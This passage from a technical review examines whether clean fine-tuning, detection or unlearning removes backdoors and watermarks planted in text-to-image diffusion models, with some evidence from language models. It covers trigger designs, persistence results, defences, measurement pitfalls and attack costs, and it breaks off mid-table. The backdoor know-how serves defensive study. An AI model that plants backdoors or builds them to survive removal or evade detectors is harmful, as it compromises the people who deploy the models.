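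The toy model also leaves out the possibility that clean training strengthens a backdoor, which may happen in real networks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared how two triggers in a language model survived fine-tuning on clean data. The ASR fell from 100 to 70 per cent for the trigger whose gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with those of the clean task, and stayed at 100 per cent for a trigger optimised to reach 0.60. They conclude that aligned gradients reinforce the backdoor. But 0.20 is also positive, so by that reasoning clean training should have slightly strengthened the first trigger. The mismatch may arise because they measured similarity at the last layer's representations rather than in the weights.

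### Learning rate

The most direct test of learning rate on an image generator used a watermark. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a 64-bit message into a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, which produces a picture piece by piece. They then fine-tuned each with LoRA for 2,500 steps on 50 unmarked images from a single category and measured the share of message bits that a decoder still read correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

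| Model | Before fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 99.5% | 82% | 70% |
| Autoregressive | 94.9% | 76% | 65% |

The higher rate clearly did more damage, but much less than the toy model predicts. In the diffusion model, the lower rate left about 65 per cent of the decoder's original margin over guessing, and the higher rate left about 40 per cent. If ten times the rate meant ten times the forgetting, only about 1 per cent would have remained. LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, and 50 images of one category use few of those directions, so fine-tuning may have been unable to remove part of the mark at either rate.

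The difference could still determine whether an owner finds the mark in a typical picture. The SleeperMark tests required at least 51 correct bits in a 64-bit message, a threshold that fewer than one unmarked picture in a million would meet. The average picture from the diffusion model had about 52 correct bits at the lower rate, which is enough to meet the threshold, but only about 45 at the higher rate.

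These models were class-conditional, meaning the user picks a category such as "goldfish" instead of writing a prompt. The mark also had no trigger and, like AquaLoRA's, appeared in every picture, so training on each unmarked image pushed the model to drop it. The experiment supports the claim that learning rate matters, but the studio cannot use it to choose a rate.

Comparing LoRA ranks at the same learning rate can also be misleading. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that the best rate for LoRA halves each time the rank quadruples, and its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support this. The earlier SleeperMark tests used one rate for ranks from 20 to 640. If the prediction holds, the best rate at rank 640 would be nearly six times lower than at rank 20, so the high-rank runs were in effect much more aggressive. The backdoor could therefore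 have faded faster at high rank partly because of the learning rate.

### How the original training ended

The state in which the attacker leaves the model can matter as much as the defender's settings. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning removed a backdoor in 11 of 11 runs in one setup and 1 of 8 in another. Both setups used the same dataset of small photographs and the same attack, BadNets, in which a small pattern in the picture makes the classifier give the attacker's label. A run counted as cleared if its final ASR was 5 per cent or less. The final ASR averaged 1.5 per cent in the first setup and 37 per cent in the second.

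The setups differed in at least the network and the share of poisoned training images (10 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second), so the comparison does not identify the cause. But it shows that the name of a method, such as "fine-tuning", does not determine the result.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers that differed only in the learning rate schedule used during the original, poisoned training. In one version the rate fell gradually toward zero, and in the other it stayed at 0.01. They applied three defences based on fine-tuning to eleven models of each kind. The defences removed the backdoor in all 33 cases when the rate had fallen, but in only 15 of 33 when it had stayed constant. The researchers describe this result but give no mechanism for it.

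The schedule also affected how fine-tuning changed clean models. The researchers applied the same defences to a practically unpoisoned counterpart of each model. For the counterparts of models attacked with another method, WaNet, accuracy rose by 1.84 points after a constant-rate schedule and fell by 0.78 points after a falling-rate one. Some of what looks like repair can therefore be fine-tuning completing unfinished training.

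The type of attack mattered even more. With the falling schedule and the same network, the three defences cleared BadNets every time but cleared four other attacks in only 1 of 69 cases. Those four attacks spread their triggers faintly over the whole picture instead of confining them to a small patch. These results don't transfer directly to text-to-image models, where the trigger is a word and the output is a picture. But they give a reason to expect that the attackers' models used in published Stable Diffusion tests, which have different training histories, will respond differently even to identical clean fine-tuning.

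### The shape of the loss around the weights

Several teams explain these differences by the shape of the loss near the backdoored weights. Let $B(\theta)$ be the loss on triggered prompts, which is low while the backdoor works. If later training moves the weights a distance $r$ in some direction, then close to a minimum

$$B(\theta_w + \delta) \approx B(\theta_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,r^2$$

where $\theta_w$ is the backdoored model's weights, $\delta$ is the movement and $h$ is the curvature in that direction. In a sharp minimum $h$ is large, and a small movement disables the backdoor. In a flat one, with $h$ a hundred times smaller, the weights can move ten times as far before the loss rises by the same amount.

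Linear mode connectivity is a way of examining this shape between two trained models. Researchers blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

and measure the loss as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The models are linearly connected if the loss stays low all the way. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that the midpoint between independently trained models often has a very high loss, whereas models that share the early part of their training are commonly connected. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the two are usually close relatives.

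In *RoMa*, Xie, Min and colleagues (2025) used linear mode connectivity as a stand-in for fine-tuning and studied how well diffusion model watermarks perform between connected models. They found that existing watermarked models tend to sit in sharp minima, and they attribute the watermarks' vulnerability to this. Their method trains the watermark and smooths the loss along the connecting path. In the workshop version, they report that removing their watermark took at least 32.83 times as many steps as removing existing ones.

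*Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) applied this idea to GANs, an earlier kind of image generator, before it was used on diffusion models. Its method adds random noise to the weights while training the watermark, so that the watermark also works at nearby weights. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that match images with captions, derives a bound in which a backdoor tolerates larger steps of training on clean data when the loss around the weights is flatter.

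Flatness would explain several of the conflicting results. SleeperMark trains its mark across thousands of prompts, which might produce a flatter minimum than teaching one picture for one prompt. Flatness could also explain why classifiers whose learning rate never fell kept their backdoors, since training at a high rate is often thought to favour flatter minima. Both explanations are conjectures. The BadT2I patch and the SemBD scene trigger both largely survived clean training, but the tests of them did not measure sharpness.

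In the same picture, some backdoors may only appear to be gone. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that if fine-tuning has not moved the weights completely out of the region around the old minimum, a watermark's owner can probably move them back without retraining on the trigger. An attacker cannot do this to the studio's private copy, but further training might do it by accident, as when Diff-Cleanse's designers pruned individual weights and the backdoors returned during fine-tuning.

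### Direction, distance and certified radius

Sharpness depends on the direction in which the weights change. A change of 0.0003 in the most damaging direction was enough to noticeably reduce SleeperMark's detection, while a random change had to reach 0.009, thirty times as large.

Qi and colleagues also simulated an attacker searching for the most damaging weight changes within a fixed total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

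| Total distance | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, ordinary check | Cert-LAS, check with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 98.4% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |

Cert-LAS, the paper's own watermark, has no trigger. It makes pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a cat" lean very slightly toward "dog" when a private copy of Stable Diffusion classifies them. The ordinary check lost the mark at a distance of 0.2 in the worst direction, where both rivals still did well. But after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on ordinary images, the same check found the mark in at least 98.7 per cent of pictures, whereas WatermarkDM's mark had disappeared. So fragility in the worst direction poorly predicts survival under clean fine-tuning, which does not search for that direction. This fits RoMa's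 emphasis on smoothing the path that fine-tuning is likely to take, and weakens any general claim that sharp minima make backdoors fade.

Cert-LAS gets its name from a certificate, a mathematical guarantee. The owner adds random noise to the suspect model's weights many times and averages the results of the check. If the watermarked model passes by a wide enough margin, the averaged check must also pass for every model whose weights satisfy

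$$\sqrt{\sum_l \frac{\lVert \delta^l \rVert_2^2}{\sigma_l^2}} \;\le\; R$$

where $\delta^l$ is the change in layer $l$ and $\sigma_l$ is the noise added to that layer. Qi and colleagues gave more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most. The limit $R$ is the certified radius, which came to 1.48 at their standard noise setting.

The guarantee covers every change within the limit, including one that an attacker has chosen to do the most damage. It does not refer to training steps, and the distance it covers is very small. If the noise were 0.01 in every layer, the permitted total distance would be about 0.015. Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 860 million weights, and the first step of an Adam-type optimiser moves nearly all of them by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, the total distance is then

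$$0.00001 \times \sqrt{860{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.29,$$

about twenty times the limit. By this rough estimate, ordinary full fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region on its first step. The certificate cannot explain why the mark survived the other 1,999 steps, and it would not have required the mark to fail either. Outside the radius, a mark may live or die.

### The images used for fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the same watermarked models on four sets of images, which provides the clearest evidence on whether the choice of clean images matters. The percentages are the shares of pictures in which the owner would detect the mark under the one-in-a-million standard.

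| Images | WatermarkDM, 400 steps | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | SleeperMark, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 13.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Art in many styles | 10.5% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Cartoons | 71.6% | 43.2% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Landscapes | 66.7% | 58.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0% | 99.5% |

WatermarkDM disappeared on all four image sets. Unlike the earlier LoRA and ControlNet runs, these runs changed the model's own weights, so detaching an added part could not restore the watermark. Depending on the images, removal took anywhere from 800 steps or fewer to between 1,600 and 2,000. SleeperMark's losses were all small, but they were largest on the sets that erased WatermarkDM fastest.

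The variety of the images does not explain why some sets removed the backdoor faster than others. Papernotes suggested that narrow data overwrite a backdoor faster, because the ControlNet backdoor faded on faces but hardly at all on ImageNet. Faces were fastest here too, but art in many styles came a close second, well ahead of the narrower cartoons and landscapes. The sets also differ in size, captions and how closely they resemble the model's original training data, and any of these could explain the order. For the studio, a 2,000-step run on one kind of picture is a poor guide to how long another kind would take.

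DreamBooth training produced a different curve, which levelled off. WatermarkDM detections fell to 25.5 per cent after 600 steps and were still at 20.9 per cent after 1,000. Detections in the earlier SleeperMark tests also levelled off at about a fifth. The linear model predicts a plateau when the training data affect only part of a backdoor, and a handful of photographs of one dog might well affect only part of it. DreamBooth's second loss term, which keeps the model's other pictures of the subject's class unchanged, probably also protects the watermark.

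### Which weights hold the backdoor and which ones move

Fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues fully fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 5,000 steps on each of six datasets at a learning rate of 0.00001. The layers that changed most were largely the same for every dataset. They included many normalisation weights, which rescale the signal inside the network, and the query and key matrices ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) of a late cross-attention layer. The layers that give the network the current denoising step changed least.

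The EvilEdit and SemBD backdoors mostly survived their tests, even though they are in cross-attention, which might seem a poor place for a lasting backdoor. A layer's weights can change a lot without disturbing a backdoor if the changes are in directions that the triggered prompt barely uses. However, Custom Diffusion, a way of teaching a model new subjects that normally trains only $W_K$ and $W_V$, reduced WatermarkDM detections to zero in 500 steps, so changes to cross-attention alone can evidently stop a trigger from working.

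The evidence on whether full fine-tuning removes backdoors better than LoRA is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA weakened the Hydra backdoors less than full fine-tuning did, but in tests of SemBD, neither method had much effect. Lyu and colleagues found that an ordinary LoRA struggled to learn a backdoor, which they attribute to LoRA learning broad, smooth changes more easily than abrupt differences between similar prompts. It might struggle to unlearn a backdoor for the same reason. But this can't be a general rule, because LoRA at rank 20 also erased WatermarkDM, even though that backdoor is also an abrupt mapping.

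Full fine-tuning and LoRA also normally run at different learning rates, and nobody has compared them after matching how much each changes the model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 100 pairs of backdoors in language models that carry out tasks, planting one backdoor and then a harmless one on top of it. The second removed the first in about 56 per cent of pairs, and neither the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning nor the type of trigger reliably predicted when this happened.

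For the text encoder and the denoiser, there is a strong argument that backdoors in frozen weights survive fine-tuning, but little direct evidence. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the generator doesn't affect their watermark if it is in the decoder, the separate part that turns a latent into a picture, because the training doesn't change the decoder. A backdoor in a frozen text encoder is in the same position. In Hydra, backdoors are trained into both the encoder and the denoiser, partly to make them last.

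Their comparison of attack methods gives some indirect support. When eight simulated attackers increased the total number of backdoors they planted from 50 to 500, the ASR of *Rickrolling the Artist*, which alters the text encoder, fell from 74.2 to 62.7 per cent. The ASR of EvilEdit, which alters cross-attention, fell much more. However, the later changes to the model came from further attacks rather than clean training, and the two methods differ in much more than which part of the model they alter.

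### Comparisons with everything else held fixed

Only a few experiments on clean data change one factor and keep the rest constant, and fewer still involve a trigger in a text prompt.

| What changed | Who tested it | Model | Trigger in a text prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether clean captions contained the trigger | Zhai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning images | Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes |
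| LoRA rank, at one learning rate | Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes |
| Learning rate of the fine-tuning | Rebuffi and colleagues | Class-conditional generators | No, the mark is always on |
| Learning rate schedule of the original training | Xu and colleagues | Image classifiers | No, the trigger is in the image |

The LoRA rank row reports a repeat of the earlier SleeperMark experiment on the same Naruto-style cartoon pictures. After 200 steps, the WatermarkDM detection rate was 68.7 per cent at rank 20 and 45.1 per cent at rank 640, a much smaller gap than in the earlier experiment, where the rates were 74.2 and 13.8 per cent. In both experiments the mark was gone after 2,000 steps at every rank.

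The studio would need two comparisons that are missing. The first would fine-tune a text-to-image model with an ordinary triggered backdoor, alongside a clean copy, at several learning rates to test whether any rate removes the backdoor before it ruins the pictures. The second would plant the same trigger and target in the text encoder of one model and the denoiser of another, then give both models identical clean training. If the encoder stays frozen, the linear model predicts that its backdoor will outlast the one in the denoiser. A run that also trains the encoder would show whether freezing is the reason.

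## How a defender could tell that a backdoor is gone

To say how many fine-tuning steps are enough, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when the backdoor is gone. Published tests use several rules, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

### Patch error and the clean model's value

Patch error has no fixed value that means success. A clean model's pictures also differ from the attacker's patch, by an amount that depends on the patch and the prompts, and the backdoor has gone only when the error reaches that amount. The share of the backdoor's effect that training has removed is therefore

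$$r = \frac{e_n - e_0}{e_{\text{clean}} - e_0}$$

where $e_0$ is the patch error before fine-tuning, $e_n$ is the error after $n$ training steps and $e_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's error on the same prompts. For the BadT2I persistence test, Zhai and colleagues state only one of these numbers, the error of 0.068 after 10,000 steps. Lin and colleagues rebuilt the patch attack for BackdoorDM and measured an error of 0.0087 while the backdoor was working. That figure is a rough substitute for $e_0$, because the two teams trained for different lengths on different versions of Stable Diffusion. With it, a clean value of 0.10 would mean that training had removed 65 per cent of the effect, and a clean value of 0.30 would mean only 20 per cent.

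### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The ASR does have a natural zero, but something has to decide which pictures contain the target. Zhai and colleagues' classifiers for patches and styles were right more than 95 per cent of the time, and those for objects more than 90 per cent. If a classifier recognises a share $s$ of the pictures that contain the target and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others, a true success rate $a$ appears as

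$$a_{\text{obs}} = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

With $s$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.1, a clean model would score 10 per cent. The 65.8 per cent that Zhai and colleagues report for their dog-to-cat backdoor would mean a true rate of about 70 per cent, and a score of 15 per cent after fine-tuning would mean a true rate of about 6 per cent. A defender can interpret a low score only by comparing it with a clean model's score from the same classifier.

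BackdoorDM illustrates how much the scoring method matters. Lin and colleagues used five methods to plant a dog-to-cat backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored each resulting model in four ways.

| Attack | ASR, image classifier | ASR, GPT-4o | Target CLIP score | Other details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 23.88 | 5.5% |
| Personalisation, new word | 76.3% | 88.7% | 19.82 | 30.3% |
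| Personalisation, DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 21.72 | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 26.68 | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 24.90 | 82.2% |

The image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, while GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, answers a question about the picture, such as whether it contains a cat. The classifier is stricter and probably misses many animals, since it recognised a dog in only about half the pictures that the same models generated from ordinary dog prompts. Using GPT-4o before fine-tuning and the classifier afterwards would show EvilEdit's ASR falling by 24 points even if the model had not changed.

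The target CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a description of what the attacker wanted. It can rank backdoors differently from both ASR columns. The Rickrolling backdoor almost always produced a cat, yet it scored lower than BadT2I, which did so less than half the time. The last column suggests this is because the Rickrolling pictures kept only 5.5 per cent of the prompt's other details, as judged by GPT-4o, and the CLIP score penalises their absence. A researcher who counted successes with a CLIP threshold could wrongly conclude that Rickrolling was the weaker backdoor.

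Lin and colleagues therefore report several measures. On triggered prompts, they measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of other details kept and, where the target is a fixed image or patch, the patch error. On ordinary prompts, they measure accuracy, FID, and how far each picture differs from the one a clean model draws from the same prompt and noise. Their results for T2IShield, a defence that edits the trigger to mean the same as an empty prompt, show why the ASR alone is not enough. The ASR fell to exactly zero on all five models, but so did the share of details kept and the accuracy on ordinary prompts, which had been between 71 and 84 per cent. Taken at face value, the results mean that the defence removed the backdoors by destroying the models, though the exact zeros are odd enough that a fault in the run or the table is also plausible. Clean fine-tuning is not among the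 four defences in the benchmark.

### Backdoors that started weak

A defender needs to compare the ASR after fine-tuning with the ASR before it. The object and style backdoors in BadT2I began at only 60 to 76 per cent ASR. A final ASR of 30 per cent would mean that a style backdoor starting at 60 had lost half its strength, but that a patch backdoor starting at 98.8 had lost 70 per cent. In the BackdoorDM tests, the dog-to-cat version of BadT2I reached only 8.3 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.0, so an ASR of 8 per cent after fine-tuning that model would mean the backdoor was almost unchanged.

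The lowest achievable score may not be zero either. A clean model sometimes generates a black-and-white photograph when the prompt doesn't request one, and a style classifier will count it as a successful attack. Computing the fraction $r$ with the ASR in place of the patch error corrects for both problems.

### How many pictures a test needs

Suppose the trigger still works with probability $p$, and a defender generates $n$ independent triggered pictures without seeing the target. The chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

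$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 triggered pictures shows the backdoor's target, the true success rate is at most about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 0.6 per cent with no successes in 500 pictures, and nearly 0.5 per cent with one success in 1,000. If the judge recognises only half the pictures that contain the target, zero detections in 1,000 pictures rule out only rates above 0.6 per cent. The prompts also need to be varied, because 1,000 pictures from ten prompts give much less information than 1,000 independent pictures.

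The limit applies only to the tested trigger. Related wordings may still work, as "puppy" did in BadT2I, and so may a different pattern, as in the short Elijah repair. One model can also carry several unrelated backdoors. Zhai and colleagues trained a single model with three triggers, one each for a patch, an object swap and a style, and each worked about as well as it did alone. Even if a test had shown that the patch trigger no longer worked, the other two could still have worked.

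Testing more wordings quickly increases the number of pictures needed. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that none of 20 wordings triggers the backdoor more than 0.3 per cent of the time, a defender needs about 2,000 pictures without the target for each wording, or 40,000 in total. Searching for an unknown trigger is harder still, because the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x has a vocabulary of about 49,000 words and word fragments, which form about 2.4 billion ordered pairs such as "beautiful cat".

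### Training without a stopping point

All these calculations require the trigger, which the studio does not know. Without it, the studio cannot compute an ASR to decide when to stop training. It can track the loss on its own data and the quality of its ordinary pictures, but a good backdoor barely affects either, so the studio could not use them to tell when the backdoor had disappeared.

The step counts in published removal tests come from researchers who knew the trigger and could measure the result. Jha and colleagues explicitly assume a defender who has the weights and the trigger phrase, but neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model. TNC-Detox, by Wang, Gu and colleagues, starts from a suspicious prompt instead. The studio has neither the trigger phrase nor a suspicious prompt.

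The studio could plant a harmless trigger and train until it stopped working. However, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark faded at very different speeds under identical fine-tuning, so removing the studio's trigger is poor evidence that a trigger an attacker designed to last is also gone.

### Detecting triggered prompts instead

If the studio cannot confirm that a backdoor is gone, it can still try to detect when someone uses it. Zhai and colleagues tested an early filter of this kind, ONION, which uses a language model to delete words that look out of place in a prompt. At its strictest setting, ONION cut the ASR of a patch backdoor from 97.8 to 17.8 per cent, but it also disrupted ordinary prompts and raised FID from 13.00 to 18.86.

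In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the prompt unchanged and observe how the image develops. Their method, NDDL, assumes that the defender has the weights and a limited set of harmless prompts but knows nothing about the trigger, which is close to the studio's position.

At each denoising step $t$, the program records the cross-attention weights, the unfinished latent and the predicted noise. It condenses them into a short list of numbers, $r_t$, which includes how widely attention spreads over the words and how much the latent has changed since the previous step. A small network, $G$, then learns from harmless prompts alone to predict how the list will change next. For a new prompt, the program measures the prediction error

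$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert r_{t+1} - \big(r_t + G(r_t, t)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. It averages the error over short windows of denoising steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. If the score is too many standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, the program flags the prompt. To find the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with filler words such as "the" or "with" and checks how far the score falls.

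For each attack, Li and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts. The attacks included MasqLoRA (the LoRA backdoor that Lyu and colleagues designed) and STEBA (a recent method that plants backdoors with less computation).

| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Invisible character or a sentence | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 98.5% | 98.5% |
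| MasqLoRA | "cool car" | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Rickrolling | One Cyrillic letter | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| STEBA | "A Object:" | 96.8% | 97.2% |

NDDL's accuracy was 91.2 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3 per cent on PixArt-α, two newer models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net as the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every word of the trigger in 98.8 per cent of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2 per cent of those with a sentence trigger. The method depends on combining its three sources of information. Against BadT2I, accuracy was between 59 and 64 per cent with any one alone and 99 per cent with all three.

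The most useful part of NDDL for the studio is finding the trigger. With a likely trigger, the studio can generate triggered pictures, compute an ASR and use it to decide when to stop training. But, as with TNC-Detox, this is possible only after a triggered prompt has reached the model.

The accuracy figures also come from tests in which half the prompts contained the trigger. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained it, and the detector misclassified 1 per cent of both triggered and clean prompts, then among a million prompts it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about one flagged prompt in a hundred would contain the trigger.

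A detector that raises no alarm is also weak evidence that fine-tuning has worked. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's error on normal behaviour is at most $\eta$ and a trigger disturbs a denoising step by $\delta$, then the error is at most $\eta$ on a harmless prompt and at least $\delta - \eta$ on a triggered one. The two ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only when $\delta$ is greater than $2\eta$. A partly faded backdoor may disturb the step by less than that and still produce the target some of the time. Li and colleagues did not test NDDL on models that had gone through clean fine-tuning, which would also change the normal behaviour that the network has to learn.

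They also did not test Hydra or a trigger based on a prompt's meaning. T2IShield includes a detector, which classified 73 to 86 per cent of their prompts correctly, depending on the attack. When Wang and colleagues ran a version of it against Hydra, its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed triggers and false alarms, was only 8 to 15 per cent. Good results against known attacks may not carry over to an attack designed with detectors in mind.

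### Damage to prompts without the trigger

An ASR of zero also doesn't rule out damage to the model's output on ordinary prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, planted a Rickrolling backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with black-and-white photographs as the target style. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, the backdoored model drew the cat in colour.

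They measured the change in the encoder's output for a prompt $x$ as

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ are the outputs of the clean and backdoored encoders. They compared 120 prompts related to the target style with 120 similar prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". On average, the related prompts had shifted 9.4 times as far as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that produces blurry pictures and 1.5 for one that produces a dog. In the black-and-white case, the match between picture and prompt fell by up to a third for the related prompts and barely changed for the others. The dog backdoor caused no significant average loss, so this kind of damage seems to affect styles more than objects.

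Chen and Zhu attribute the damage to a conflict in the attack's training, which pulls triggered prompts toward the target while holding ordinary prompts in place. This stretches the region around the target. The damage barely changes standard quality scores because they average over all kinds of captions. For example, if one caption in 500 asks for a black-and-white photograph and the match score for each of those captions falls by 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.0002.

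Chen and Zhu also argue that disabling the trigger would not repair this damage, because a defence such as T2IShield changes what the trigger means but barely changes the encoder's response to other prompts. They infer this from how such defences work and do not measure a repaired encoder to confirm it. Replacing the encoder with an original copy would fix both the trigger and the drift.

Clean fine-tuning might remove the drift more effectively than the trigger, since ordinary data can contain correctly captioned black-and-white photographs, which train the damaged region directly. The studio could also look for drift without knowing the trigger, by comparing the downloaded encoder's outputs with the original's and checking whether unusual shifts cluster around one style. This method would work only for some backdoors. Chen and Zhu found almost no damage from a version that learned one new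 word and left the encoder's other weights unchanged, and they did not study backdoors in the denoiser.

### Erased behaviour that returns

A test result may no longer hold a week later if the studio keeps training the model. The clearest evidence comes from concept erasure. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated pictures can bring back erased concepts, even when nobody is trying to revive them.

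How much training it takes to revive an erased concept depends on the concept and the erasure method. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 500 pictures in ten stages. With one common erasure method, which changes the weights outside cross-attention, golf balls returned after only 50 pictures and Van Gogh's style returned more than halfway through the run. A variant that changes only cross-attention delayed the return of golf balls and prevented the return of Van Gogh's style throughout the run. A third method, Receler, resisted revival of both concepts. The run began with the pictures closest in meaning to the erased concept, so the first 50 were the most likely to revive it. The paper reports the number of pictures but not the number of training steps.

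Aladawi and colleagues counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of pictures and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. They compared two defences that make revival harder. Recognition of Van Gogh's style peaked at 28.6 per cent with one, which counted as no revival, and at 35.2 per cent with the other, which counted as revival. Both defences would have had the same result if the threshold had been 25 or 40 per cent.

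*Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) reports that several techniques could always make models draw a concept that had been erased from them, and concludes that existing erasure methods do not remove the information at all.

An attacker can also plan for the removal. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*, studied models that take a picture and an instruction. They added a small patch to some training pictures for a concept, then had the model unlearn that concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one popular unlearning method, the model appeared to have forgotten Van Gogh's style in 96 per cent of tests without the patch. With the patch, the style came back in 91 per cent of cases. For dogs, the trigger succeeded in 55 per cent of cases with that method and 23 per cent with another. Longer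 unlearning weakened the trigger quickly at first and then more slowly, and in some settings the attack success rate stayed above 50 per cent after 1,000 epochs.

A rival attack that used adversarial prompts revived Van Gogh's style just as often, at 91 per cent, so most of the surviving trace may come from the concept itself rather than the planted patch. Huang and colleagues also found that, on triggered inputs, the unlearned model's noise predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.978 with the poisoned model's, compared with 0.854 for a clean model's. But the unlearned model started from the poisoned model's weights, so some extra similarity is expected. They do not report how close the unlearned model came to the clean one, which would test removal more directly.

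These tests mostly involve concepts the model learned during its very long original training, whereas an attacker usually plants a backdoor in a few thousand steps or fewer. The closest evidence on revived backdoors comes from other kinds of model. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), researchers took several repaired models that process both images and text and trained them further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR after as few as 50 examples, while those repaired by the researchers' own method resisted much longer. The researchers did not compare these models with one that had never carried a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the fast recovery came from traces of the old backdoor and how much from ordinary learning.

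*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows why a clean model is needed as a control. The researchers searched for small changes to triggered inputs that would make repaired classifiers misbehave again. They found such changes, but the same changes also fooled a clean classifier. They had to penalize any effect on the clean model before they could treat a success as evidence that part of the backdoor had survived the repair.

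## What removal costs compared with the attack

The studio was going to fine-tune its downloaded model anyway, so only the extra compute needed to remove a backdoor matters to it. Training steps are a poor unit for measuring this because one step may process a single image or 64, and a step of the SemBD attack, which only adjusts how cross-attention handles encoded text, processes none. GPU-hours are a better unit, though newer cards do more work per hour.

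The papers report running times and hardware but not dollar costs, so the figures below assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This price was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not a market quote. It doesn't affect the ratio of removal cost to attack cost when both run on the same card. Figures marked "reported" come directly from a paper, and those marked "derived" are calculated from reported figures.

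### The budget of the BadT2I attack

Zhai and colleagues trained all their backdoors on four Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs with a batch size of 16. The patch backdoor took 2,000 steps and finished within two hours, which is at most 8 GPU-hours. The object and style backdoors took 8,000 steps each, which at the same pace would be at most 32 GPU-hours each.

The attack needed little data. For an object swap, the researchers picked 250 captioned pictures of each object, 500 in all. For patches and styles, they used captioned pictures from the LAION collection and did not have to find special examples.

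The paper does not specify whether the four cards shared a batch of 16 or each had its own. If they shared it, the patch attack drew 32,000 images and the object swap 128,000. If each card had its own, the totals were 128,000 and 512,000, and the object swap drew each of its 500 pictures about 1,000 times instead of 256. The GPU-hours are the same either way, because they are calculated from the running time and the number of cards.

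Wang, Guo and colleagues, who designed the rival method EvilEdit, later timed the public BadT2I code on a single A800, a GPU similar to the A100, with 500 training examples. It took 43,962 seconds, or 12.2 GPU-hours, well below the bound of 32. They do not state the number of steps, but if it was the usual 8,000, each step took about 5.5 seconds.

### How the price of an attack fell

Wang, Guo and colleagues timed three earlier attacks and their own on the same card. All the figures in this table are reported.

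| Attack | Time on one A800 | Training data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
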